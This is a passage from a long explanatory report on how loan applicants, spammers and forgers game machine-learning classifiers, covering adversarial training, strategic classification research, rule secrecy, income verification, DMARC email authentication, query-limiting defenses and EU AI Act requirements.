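Adversarial training helped the neural network on three of the four datasets, and by far the most on loans. Its score of 0.316 there was even slightly above the 0.308 that the unprotected network achieved without an attack. That is still not good, since a random ranking would score about 0.20. The attack also took only ten steps, and one with more steps might find changes that this one missed.

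Outlier clipping replaces any number more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. It gave no benefit on loans and made the results worse on the other datasets. The incomes in the Twente data show why. Clipping affects only those above roughly $259,000, so it doesn't change a stated income that an applicant has raised from $50,000 to $56,000. Clipping can also hide real evidence. If someone uses a stolen card to buy something far more expensive than usual, the size of the purchase is a warning, and clipping makes it look more ordinary.

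The ensemble scored best on real card transactions, but that test set contained only about ten frauds, and the ensemble did very badly on the other datasets. On online card transactions, where 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, its PR-AUC of 0.030 was no better than a random ranking. Averaging several models offers little protection if the same change misleads more than one of them.

### Sending suspicious applications to a tougher model

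Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining to defend*, proposed keeping two models for peer-to-peer loans. A detector sends applications that look manipulated to a model hardened by adversarial training, and the ordinary model handles the rest.

The detector uses SHAP values, which divide a model's score for one applicant into contributions from each feature. For a weighted sum, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The invented lender from the first section used the score 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt-to-income ratio. If its average applicant has an income of 45 and a ratio of 14%, the average score is 0.85.

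| Application | Contribution of income | Contribution of ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: income 40, ratio 15% | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| False: income 50, ratio 12% | +0.25 | +0.20 | 1.30 |

If a classifier uses only two features, a false application looks much like one from an honest applicant who earns 50. When it uses dozens, an altered record may have an unusual pattern, such as several self-reported features that all strongly favour approval and a repayment history that counts against it.

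The two-model system raised the ROC AUC on unaltered applications by 0.0541 compared with adversarial training alone, and it performed just as well under attack. This suggests that hardening a model can substantially reduce its performance on unaltered applications. A loss of 0.054 would be greater than the loss that any of the four attacks caused in the unprotected Lending Club models of Niewzwaag and colleagues.

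The system depends on its detector, because any altered application the detector misses goes to the ordinary model, which has no protection against manipulation. The system matched the hardened model under attack, so the detector must have recognised nearly all the altered applications that the ordinary model would have misclassified. That is easier when a program has altered them all in the same way, as the FGSM results showed. An applicant who knows about the detector can look for a set of false entries whose contributions resemble those of an honest borrower.

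## Can a lender publish its rule and still withstand gaming?

Adversarial training protects a model against changes up to a limit that the developer has to guess. Applicants instead decide what to change by weighing the money and effort it would take against what the loan is worth to them. A lender that can estimate both can predict how applicants will respond to a rule. Researchers who study *strategic classification* look for the rule that works best after people have responded to it. A lender could publish such a rule because its accuracy wouldn't depend on secrecy.

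### Raising the cutoff in advance

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury (here the lender) announces a rule and must stick to it. Contestant (the applicant) then changes their features if approval is worth more to them than the change costs. The lender succeeds when its decision is right for the applicant's original features. This is a Stackelberg competition, the economists' term for a game in which one side commits first.

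Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those whose true score is at least 50 will repay. Anyone can raise their score at €100 per point without becoming a safer borrower. A loan is worth €1,000 to each applicant, so applicants will pay for any increase of less than 10 points that gets them approved.

| True score | Will repay? | Published cutoff of 50 | Published cutoff of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
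| 42 | No | Pays €800, approved | Refused |
| 47 | No | Pays €300, approved | Refused |
| 52 | Yes | Approved | Pays €800, approved |
| 58 | Yes | Approved | Pays €200, approved |
| 65 | Yes | Approved | Approved |

With a cutoff of 50, both bad risks can game the rule and get approved. With a cutoff of 60, neither can, and the lender judges all five applicants correctly. Two applicants still game the rule, but both would have repaid anyway. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses a similar example, also with a true cutoff of 50, to make the same point that qualified people must spend extra effort because others might cheat.

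How easily the lender can find the best rule depends on what it costs applicants to change their records. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases where that cost is the difference between two values, such as the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. Every applicant who needs to change then chooses the cheapest record the lender accepts, so the lender only has to decide how expensive that record should be. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the best rule as intractable to compute.

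Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with costs based on the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a review. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But they simulated the gaming, so the test couldn't show whether real people respond as the theory predicts.

### Weight divided by cost

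With a single cutoff, applicants move just far enough to pass. Some lenders also offer larger loans to people with higher scores, which makes every extra point worth having. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, model this case. The lender adds up features, each multiplied by a weight *β*. A person who raises a feature by *s* gains *βs* and pays ½*cs*², where *c* is the manipulation cost of that feature. The cost is quadratic because each further change is harder than the one before. The person stops when the next bit of change would cost as much as it earns, which happens when *cs* = *β*, so

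*s* = *β* / *c*

If a feature has a weight of 2, people raise it by 4 when its cost is 0.5 but by only 0.2 when its cost is 10.

Suppose everyone faces the cost of 0.5. Every score then rises by 2 × 4 = 8. The lender can subtract 8 from the constant term of its formula, which returns every applicant to the score they would have had without gaming. The lender loses nothing, but each applicant has spent ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4 for no gain. An applicant who stopped gaming alone would save 4 but lose 8, so nobody has a reason to stop. In a simulation in their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) confirm that when everyone is equally good at gaming, easier manipulation doesn't make the predictions worse, but people waste more effort.

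Gaming damages prediction because applicants differ in how much it costs them to game. If half the applicants face a cost of 0.5 and the other half a cost of 10, the first half's scores rise by 8 and the rest by 0.4. Subtracting the average rise of 4.2 from every score leaves half the scores 3.8 too high and half 3.8 too low. A high score might now belong to a good borrower or to someone who can game the rule easily, and the lender can't tell them apart by subtracting a constant.

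An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour, *x*. The robust method instead fits the behaviour that the weights themselves will produce:

minimise over *α* and *β*: average of [ *y* − *α* − *β*(*x* + *β*/*c*ᵢ) ]²

Here *y* is the right decision for a person, *α* is the constant, and *c*ᵢ is that person's manipulation cost. The weight *β* appears twice because a larger weight uses more of the information in a feature but also gives people more reason to change that feature.

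In an invented case, the right decision is exactly 2*x*, natural behaviour has a variance of 25, and half the people face each of the two costs above, regardless of their *x*. The table gives the average squared error for three weights, with the constant adjusted for each weight.

| Weight | Error if nobody games | Error added by gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 1.67 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
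| 1.00 | 25.0 | 0.9 | 25.9 |

The best weight is about 1.67. It would be the wrong choice if nobody gamed the rule, but it cuts the total error by a third when applicants do. Halving the weight nearly eliminates the damage from gaming, but discards too much information. When there are several features, the method also shifts weight towards the ones that are harder to manipulate.

Gaming sometimes makes predictions better. If safe borrowers find a feature easier to change than risky ones do, a change in it is evidence that a borrower is safe, and the method can give that feature more weight.

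Lenders more often deal with gaming by retraining. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how badly retraining can fail, an ordinary rule had a squared error of 4,198 once people had responded to it. Retraining cut the error to 1,491, but it rose to 4,215 in the next round and kept swinging after that. The robust rule's error was 6.9. Retraining did better in a simulation based on real phone data, where it came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. Four rounds could take a lender six years if it waits 18 months each time to see who defaults.

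### Paying people to game an app

To test the method on real people, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The participants installed an app modeled on the apps of Kenya's phone-based lenders. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of how they used their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

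In some weeks, participants were paid the same amount whatever they did, which revealed their natural behaviour. In others, the app paid them to change one thing, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used the size of the change to estimate the manipulation cost. A typical participant would send about 29 more texts a week if paid one cent per text, but would make only about two more calls if paid one cent per outgoing call. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, which harms prediction. Those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

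In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as having a certain trait, such as a high income. Some learned only which trait would earn the money. Others also saw the exact weights and a calculator with sliders that showed what each change would earn. The table compares the weights for income, in cents per action.

| Behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule |
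|---|---|---|
| Call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Text received | +0.07 | not used |
| Text sent or received in the evening | not used | −0.12 |

High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard rule deducted money for each text sent. Dividing this penalty by the cost of cutting back on texts gives a predicted drop of about 11 texts a week for a typical participant. The robust rule's penalty is smaller, so the predicted drop is only about three.

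Participants who knew only the trait often guessed wrong about how to appear to have it. Across all the traits, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule penalised. When participants could see the weights, 75% of the changes were in the direction the rule rewarded. Most of these individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The next table shows the typical error in dollars, which is the gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid for their actual traits.

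| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Compared with keeping the standard rule hidden, disclosing it raised error by 23%. Disclosing the robust rule instead raised error by 9.3% from the same baseline, a 59% smaller increase. The robust rule performed about 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden. In their 2020 draft, Björkegren and colleagues had put the loss from disclosure with the robust rule at about 8%. The appendix from August 2026 repeats the dollar figures in the table.

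The margin of error on the 9.3% runs from about 1% to 18%. When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower across all traits, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, its error was 5% lower, which could easily be chance.

The experiment predicted traits such as income, intelligence and marital status rather than loan repayment. The predictions were also weak, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' incomes. Björkegren and colleagues chose traits partly because the standard and robust rules differed for them, and they acknowledge that this favours traits whose rules are sensitive to manipulation. The robust method's advantage may therefore be smaller elsewhere. Each rule used at most three features, partly so that participants could read it on a small screen, whereas a credit model made of hundreds of decision trees has no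 short list of weights to publish.

Most lenders couldn't run an experiment like this for every feature, but they may not need to. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30), but in a simulation for income, a rule based on them achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from using the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made practically no difference. A lender may gain a lot just by knowing which features are very easy to manipulate.

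### Does it help to keep the rule secret?

The Kenyan results support the usual argument for secrecy. Both rules did best when participants couldn't see them, and those who had to guess the rule often changed their behavior in the wrong direction. But each challenge lasted less than a week, and a lender may use the same rule for years.

Hardt and colleagues warn that a secret rule may leak, or that outsiders may work it out from the lender's decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Volunteers have donated their credit data to a project that tries to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau.

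According to *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021), secrecy can hurt even a lender that has prepared for gaming. In the earlier cutoff example, the lender raises its cutoff to 60 because it expects the applicant with a true score of 52 to pay for 8 more points. If the cutoff is secret and this applicant guesses that it is 55, they pay €300 to reach 55 and are refused. The lender loses a good customer because of a five-point mistake that publishing the cutoff would have prevented.

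Ghalme and colleagues measured this effect with 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper. They simulated applicants who each saw a sample of past decisions, inferred a rule from them, and changed features such as their available credit to satisfy it. The lender used the method of Hardt and colleagues. When applicants had seen only a few decisions, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The reduction was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than any real borrower could collect.

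Creditworthy applicants suffered most. When they had only a few decisions to learn from, the lender wrongly refused roughly half of those it would have approved under a public rule. Prosper's records also include a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate what particular users would learn from their contacts. In the simulation, one user would have been approved on her true features, but she changed them because nearly all her contacts had been refused, and the change led the lender to refuse her.

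This seems to contradict the Kenyan experiment, where hiding the robust rule made it more accurate, but the two lenders were in different positions. The Kenyan rule paid a little more for every point, so a participant who guessed wrong lost only a few cents. The simulated lender had a cutoff that good applicants could reach only by gaming correctly. A lender that wants to keep its rule secret should therefore not raise its cutoff as if applicants could see the rule. The Kenyan evidence is stronger on how people behave, because participants were responding to real money, whereas Ghalme and colleagues assumed that applicants would act on whatever rule they had inferred. They also measured accuracy against Prosper's own risk scores rather than repayment.

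### What a refused applicant can ask

Lenders can't keep everything secret. In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must give the applicant an adverse-action notice that states the specific main reasons or explains how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

European law goes further for automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which personal data the check had used and how. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that this would reveal trade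 secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

An explanation of that kind can also help someone who wants to cheat. The applicant in the first section who earned 40,000 would learn that a stated income of about 46,100 would have been enough. But that figure won't help them cheat if the lender verifies incomes. Reasons based on the credit bureau's record, such as two late payments, are also of little help to a cheat, because the record is harder to falsify.

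An adverse-action notice also reveals much less than the Kenyan app did. It gives the main reasons for one refusal, without weights or a calculator. The 23% and 9.3% losses therefore probably overstate how much accuracy a lender would lose by sending such notices, though nobody in the experiment received only a list of reasons.

### When changing a feature makes a borrower safer

Supporters of disclosure also argue that people can't improve if they don't know what counts. Hardt and colleagues leave improvement out of their game. They judge every decision by the applicant's original features, so any change counts as gaming, even paying off a debt.

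Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 draft that they make the same simplification. They give the example of a student who tries to game a test by studying and ends up knowing more. Their method isn't designed for such cases. A lender that applied it to debt repayment might find that borrowers readily pay off debts to raise their scores, and conclude that it should give debt less weight, which would discourage the repayment it wants.

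Suppose two applicants each have a 13% risk of default, and each does something that raises their score above the cutoff. One opens another bank account, which leaves the risk at 13%. The other pays off a credit card, which lowers it to 9%. If the lender loses €8,000 on a bad loan and earns €1,000 on a good one, as before, it can expect to lose €170 on the first applicant and make €190 on the second. So a rule is worth publishing if it rewards paying off cards, but not if it rewards opening accounts.

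Past loan records may show that people with low card debt default less without showing why. Low debt may make repayment easier, or careful people may both keep their debt low and repay their loans. In the second case, a careless borrower who pays off a card just to pass the test is no more likely to repay the loan. To find out, a lender could encourage a randomly chosen group of borrowers to pay off their cards and see whether they default less than the rest. Miller, Milli and Hardt sum up the connection between gaming and causation in the title of a 2020 paper, *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*.

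People's responses to a published rule can provide similar evidence. If many applicants open accounts after a lender announces that accounts count, and they default as often as before, the lender has learned that accounts don't make borrowers safer. Ghalme and colleagues mention work by Bechavod and others, which found that manipulation can help identify the features that really matter. The lender still has to make the loans and wait to see whether borrowers repay.

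### What a stricter rule costs honest applicants

In the example with five applicants, the cutoff of 60 was perfect for the lender, but the applicants with true scores of 52 and 58 paid €1,000 between them to prove what was already true. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the *social burden* of a rule. They define it as the average cost that people who deserve approval would have to pay to get it:

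social burden = average, over everyone who would repay, of the lowest cost of reaching an accepted record

For the three good borrowers in the example, the burden is zero with a cutoff of 50 and €333 with a cutoff of 60. Milli and colleagues proved that if looking like a safer borrower always costs more, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary cutoff after people respond also imposes a higher burden. The lender's best rule imposes the highest burden of any worth considering, because a stricter one would be worse for both the lender and the borrowers.

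A lender can choose a cutoff in between. With a cutoff of 55, the applicant at 47 pays €800 and gets a loan they won't repay, but the burden on good borrowers is only €100. Raising the cutoff from 55 to 60 saves the lender €8,000 for each applicant like the one at 47, and costs good borrowers an extra €233 each on average. If there are more than about 34 good borrowers for every such applicant, the good borrowers lose more in total than the lender saves, but the lender has no financial reason to count their loss.

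The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to raise their scores. Someone whose parents have an old credit card account in good standing may be able to join it for free, while someone else would have to pay to join a stranger's. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan drew attention to such differences between groups in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019). The table extends the example to two groups with the same five true scores, one paying €100 for each extra point and the other €200.

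| Cutoff | Errors, €100 group | Burden | Errors, €200 group | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Approves 42 and 47 | €0 | Approves 47 | €0 |
| 55 | Approves 47 | €100 | None | €200 |
| 60 | None | €333 | Refuses 52 | €667 |

No single cutoff is right for both groups. With a cutoff of 60, the good borrower with a score of 52 gets a loan in the first group but not in the second, where the 8 extra points would cost €1,600 and the loan is worth only €1,000. The gap between the two groups' burdens also grows as the cutoff rises, from nothing to €100 and then to €333. Milli and colleagues proved that the gap can grow this way in general, so a lender that makes its rule more robust may also widen the difference between groups.

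The lender could set a separate cutoff for each group if it knew who faced which costs, but it usually doesn't. Discrimination law would also generally forbid separate cutoffs for some groups, such as men and women. The lender can help both groups more by relying less on features people can buy. If no applicant could raise their score without becoming a safer borrower, the lender could publish the true cutoff of 50, and nobody who deserved a loan would have to pay extra to get it.

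## What protection is needed besides a stronger model?

Lenders, mailbox providers and banks can also make manipulation harder without changing their classifiers, for example by checking inputs at their source or limiting how often someone can try.

### Checking income at its source

A lender can compare a stated income with records that it gets directly from the applicant's employer, tax authority or bank.

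Such checks can expose a lot of exaggeration. National Mortgage News reports that one lender compared 100 of its stated-income loans with US tax records. In 90 of them, the stated income was at least 5% higher than in the tax records, and in almost 60 it was more than 50% higher. Some of these borrowers may have told the lender the truth and understated their income to the tax authority. Equifax's *Navigating Credit Line Increases in a Volatile Economy* gives a much lower figure, with up to 5% of loan applicants misstating their income by 20% or more, and says that those who overstated it were more likely to fall at least 60 days behind. Equifax sells income checks, so it benefits if lenders worry about misstated incomes.

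It is less clear how many defaults verification prevents. Garmaise found a much stronger link between suspicious asset figures and missed payments when the lender hadn't verified the assets. But borrowers who choose not to verify their figures may be riskier for other reasons. To measure the effect, a lender could verify a random half of its applicants and compare default rates between the two halves.

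Verifying income can pay for itself even if few applicants lie. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants overstate their income, and 15 of those 50 would default. If the lender loses €8,000 on each bad loan and earns €1,000 on each good one, refusing all 50 avoids €120,000 in losses and gives up €35,000 in profit. The lender gains €85,000, so verifying all 1,000 applicants is worthwhile if it costs less than €85 each. However, verification takes honest applicants' time and reduces their privacy, and some have no records to show.

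### Proving who sent a message

An email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use one to deliver the message, and the recipient sees the other. A phisher can write a bank's address in the visible one. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, describe three standards that make this harder:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the list for the domain in the delivery address.
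- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered the body or certain other parts of the message since the sender signed it.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the visible one. The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail: do nothing, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

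Suppose a phisher who owns offers.example sends a message that appears to come from bank.example. The message can pass SPF and DKIM because the phisher controls offers.example, but it fails DMARC because neither result applies to bank.example.

Since February 2024, Google has required anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use all three. Dark Reading's *Time to Get Strict With DMARC* reports that, according to Google, Gmail users then received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion so far in 2024. If both figures cover the same period, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. An earlier, weaker rule had already cut such messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

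These figures count unauthenticated mail, not fraud, and much of the fall may come from legitimate companies that corrected their settings. Wen reports that Gmail users encountered 35% fewer scams early in the 2024 holiday season than a year before, but credits Gmail's new security features in general. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says Gmail began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections, but gives no figure for the effect on phishing.

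A phisher can pass all three checks by using a domain of their own. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), warns that a pass doesn't make a message safe, and that DMARC doesn't cover lookalike domains or false display names. Liu and colleagues found that only 10% of the phishing emails in one public collection forged the sender's address.

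Many domain owners also don't ask email providers to act on messages that fail authentication. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* examined the million most popular domains in July 2026. Of these, 458,467 published a DMARC policy, but only 46.9% of those policies called for quarantining or rejecting all failing messages. The Internet Society found a higher share, 64.0%, in a different sample.

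Owners hesitate because a wrong setting can block their own mail. In January 2020, according to *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024), 30.0% of clean messages passed DMARC, compared with 10.4% of phishing. A provider that rejected every failure would have stopped nearly 90% of the phishing but also lost 70% of the clean mail. Authentication has since become more common, but forwarding and mailing lists still cause failures. If a provider rejects messages from a mailing list, the list's software may treat the subscriber's address as invalid and unsubscribe them. Herr and Levine therefore tell providers never to reject a message only because the sender requests it in a policy.

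### A second check that fails differently

Suppose a banknote machine makes two checks, and each misses 10% of forgeries. If the misses are independent, only 1% of forgeries pass both. But if every forgery that passes the first check also passes the second, the second check adds nothing, and the machine still accepts 10%. FraudBench's ensemble often failed because its members missed the same cases.

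DMARC and the PiMRef detector work better together against emails that impersonate an organisation, because each can catch phishing that the other misses. A phisher who forges the organisation's real domain passes PiMRef but fails DMARC. One who uses their own domain can pass DMARC, but PiMRef can detect that it isn't the organisation's. Liu and colleagues report that, on 12,289 real emails, PiMRef caught 80.5% to 87.1% of phishing, and about 90% of its alarms were correct. A criminal who has taken over a genuine account can pass both checks, so a company should confirm any change of bank details by telephone, using a number it already has.

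Banknote machines benefit most from independent checks, because their sensors measure few properties. A bank can add checks on the account, such as delaying withdrawals after an unusual series of cash deposits. Such checks would have made the 2013 Moscow fraud harder even though the machines accepted the notes.

Each extra check adds false rejections. Two independent checks that each reject 1% of genuine notes together reject almost 2%. A bank can reduce the harm by delaying only large or unusual deposits, but a shopkeeper who deposits a busy weekend's takings may still have to wait.

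### Limiting the number of tries

Repeated attempts show an attacker where the threshold is. Suppose an applicant who earns €40,000 knows that the lender's minimum is between €40,000 and €60,000. The applicant first claims €50,000, then tries €45,000 if approved or €55,000 if refused, and keeps halving the range. After *n* applications, the remaining uncertainty is

€20,000 / 2ⁿ

With six applications, an applicant can find the minimum income to within about €313, while two leave a range of €5,000. Limiting applications therefore helps if a larger lie is more likely to attract attention, but not if nobody checks incomes, because the applicant can claim €60,000 the first time.

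Software can also look for attempts that resemble each other. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that such a system stores past inputs and compares each new one with them. If a new input is too similar to a stored one, the system rejects it or bans the account. One system, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to 0%, but attackers later found ways around it.

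In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) evaded the detector Blacklight with nearly identical inputs that its quick comparison method failed to match. They then built a detector that also examines how the classifier's answers change over time, since an attacker chooses each input in response to earlier answers. In tests on image classifiers, it detected every attack with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for a leading alternative.

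A lender may get worse results than those tests did. The attacks in the tests can take tens of thousands of attempts, while a dishonest loan officer may need only a dozen. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also points out that honest inputs can look alike. For example, two nurses at the same hospital might submit nearly identical applications. Even at a 6% false alarm rate, a lender would have to question 600 of every 10,000 honest applicants.

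Limits work best when attackers can't easily get another identity. A bank that verifies its customers can count the suspect notes each one deposits, across all its machines, and investigate after two or three. But a spammer can open new mailboxes and register new domains. Google counts all messages from the same main domain together, but Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed only 3,083 test messages to find useful words for one filter. That is below Google's threshold for a bulk sender, even if the spammer sent them all in one day. Some attackers don't need to test at all, and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that monitoring can't detect an attack prepared entirely on the attacker's own computer.

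Honest users suffer if they can't correct a mistake. A lender can let applicants change a figure but ask for proof when the change would turn a refusal into an approval. Mail providers have a similar problem when they explain why they rejected a message. Herr and Levine note that the explanation may help an attacker get past the filter next time, but may also help an honest sender find a faulty setting. Gmail tells senders when they have broken its authentication rules, which reveals little because those rules are public.

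### Keeping bad examples out of training

A mail provider can delay training on new messages, remove those that look designed to mislead, and test each new filter on a fixed set of messages that people have labelled. If the old filter wrongly blocks 2 of 2,000 legitimate messages and the new one blocks 40, the provider should keep the old one and investigate. This would catch the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

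A narrow attack is harder to catch. If poisoning affects only 1 legitimate message in 10,000, a random test set of 2,000 has an 18% chance of including any affected messages. A company could add messages from its main suppliers and customers to the test set, but it can't anticipate every sender that an attacker might target.

A lender protects its training data mostly by verifying it. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 borrowers lied about their income. If the lender checked the incomes before retraining, the new model could learn that people who really earn the stated amount are good risks. Banknote machines are much less exposed if the manufacturer trains them only on notes that experts have examined.

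These precautions take time, and a new spam trick keeps working in the meantime. They can also hurt honest people whose data is unusual. If a provider discards messages in a language that few of its users write, its filter won't learn what legitimate mail in that language looks like.

### Retraining may never settle

Monitoring should include signs of possible manipulation that appear before the outcome is known. If applicants' stated incomes rise by 8% in three months while wages rise by 1%, a lender can start checking those incomes long before anyone misses a payment. Some honest applicants who have just had a pay rise will then have to prove it.

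Once a manipulation is known, the usual response is to retrain. Björkegren and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this back-and-forth will ever settle. The example from the previous section shows why. The right decision is 2*x*, *x* has a variance of 25, and people raise the feature by the rule's weight divided by their manipulation cost. Half of them have a cost of 10. If the lender retrains after each response, the new weight is

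new weight = 50 / (25 + *v* × old weight²)

where *v* is the variance of 1/cost across applicants, a measure of how unequal they are at gaming. The table shows what happens when the other half have a cost of 0.5, as before, and when gaming is much easier for them.

| Round of retraining | Weight, other half's cost 0.5 | Weight, other half's cost 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.28 |
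| 2 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.70 |

In the first case, retraining settles quickly. In the second, a high weight leads to so much gaming that the feature looks almost useless, so the lender cuts the weight. People then stop gaming, the feature looks useful again, and the lender restores most of the weight. The weight ends up alternating between about 1.6 and 0.4.

Retraining suits spam filters best because providers get results quickly and can correct a bad update within hours. Lenders wait too long for results, so they would do better to verify the manipulated feature or stop using it.

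### What people can review

A person can notice what a classifier doesn't measure, such as whether a banknote is printed in black and white, but people rarely have time to look at everything. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages each minute. For people to spend ten seconds on one in a thousand of them, Google would need almost 1,700 reviewers working at any moment. Google uses software instead, and 9to5Google's *Gmail's latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that a language model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before.

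Human review is more manageable for banknotes. The machine in the earlier example rejected about 1,014 of a million notes, which one person could examine in eight and a half hours at 30 seconds each. But only 14 of those would be forged, so the reviewer might grow careless after seeing so many genuine ones. The reviewer would also never see a forgery that the machine accepted, unless the bank sent a random sample of accepted notes for review.

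Lenders can afford to have people review more of their decisions, because more money is at stake in a loan than in an email or a banknote. The reviewer needs information that the applicant didn't supply, since a well-forged payslip may get past a person as easily as it gets past the model. Sales staff who earn commission on approved loans shouldn't do the review. Review makes honest applicants wait longer, but it also gives them a chance to explain something that the model misread.

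### When one protection weakens another

Stricter sender rules may concentrate email in fewer providers. Berezin found that the share of popular domains running their own mail servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, and that Google and Microsoft now receive mail for 38.6%. This may be partly because small operators struggle to get their mail accepted. A large provider can afford better filters, but a spammer who gets past Google's or Microsoft's can reach far more people.

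Strict income checks can shut out good borrowers. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida (2015) concluded that US rules that had almost eliminated loans with little documentation would restrict credit for the self-employed. Suppose the lender that gained €85,000 by refusing 50 dishonest applicants did so by demanding payroll records from everyone, and therefore also refused 100 honest, self-employed applicants. If 95 of those 100 would have repaid and 5 would have defaulted, the lender gives up €55,000, nearly two-thirds of its gain.

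If the lender accepts bank statements from these applicants instead, forgery becomes useful again. The lender could avoid both problems for many of them by getting their account records directly from their banks, with their permission.

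## What do laws and supervisors require?

Central banks test whether a banknote machine is good enough by feeding forged notes into it. EU and US rules on credit models contain no comparable test, and mail providers largely set their own standards for spam filters.

| | Who tests the classifier | Official pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Euro banknote machines | A national central bank | No counterfeit in the test accepted as genuine |
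| EU credit models, from December 2027 | The company that developed the model | None so far |
| US banks' credit models | The bank | None |
| Spam filters | The mail provider | None |

### High risk, but no pass mark

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these systems by use, and Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025) places credit scoring in points 5(b) and 5(c). The credit entry covers only individuals and excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore run two classifiers on the same application under different rules. The model that estimates the applicant's credit risk would count as high-risk, while one that looks for altered figures might not, even though its mistakes can do the applicant more harm.

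Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider (the company that develops the system, which may be the bank itself) must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. The Article does not specify how large a change to the input a model must withstand or what share of attacks may succeed. For credit models, the provider checks its own compliance and documents the result, so no outside examiner has to approve a model before a bank uses it.

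It is also unclear how much everyday manipulation Article 15 covers. The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and a false income figure fits that description. But a lender could argue that its model handled the figure correctly, that a loan officer would have made the same decision, and that the problem is ordinary fraud. Gaming is even harder to classify, because an applicant who opens another bank account to raise their score submits only true information.

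### Postponed to December 2027

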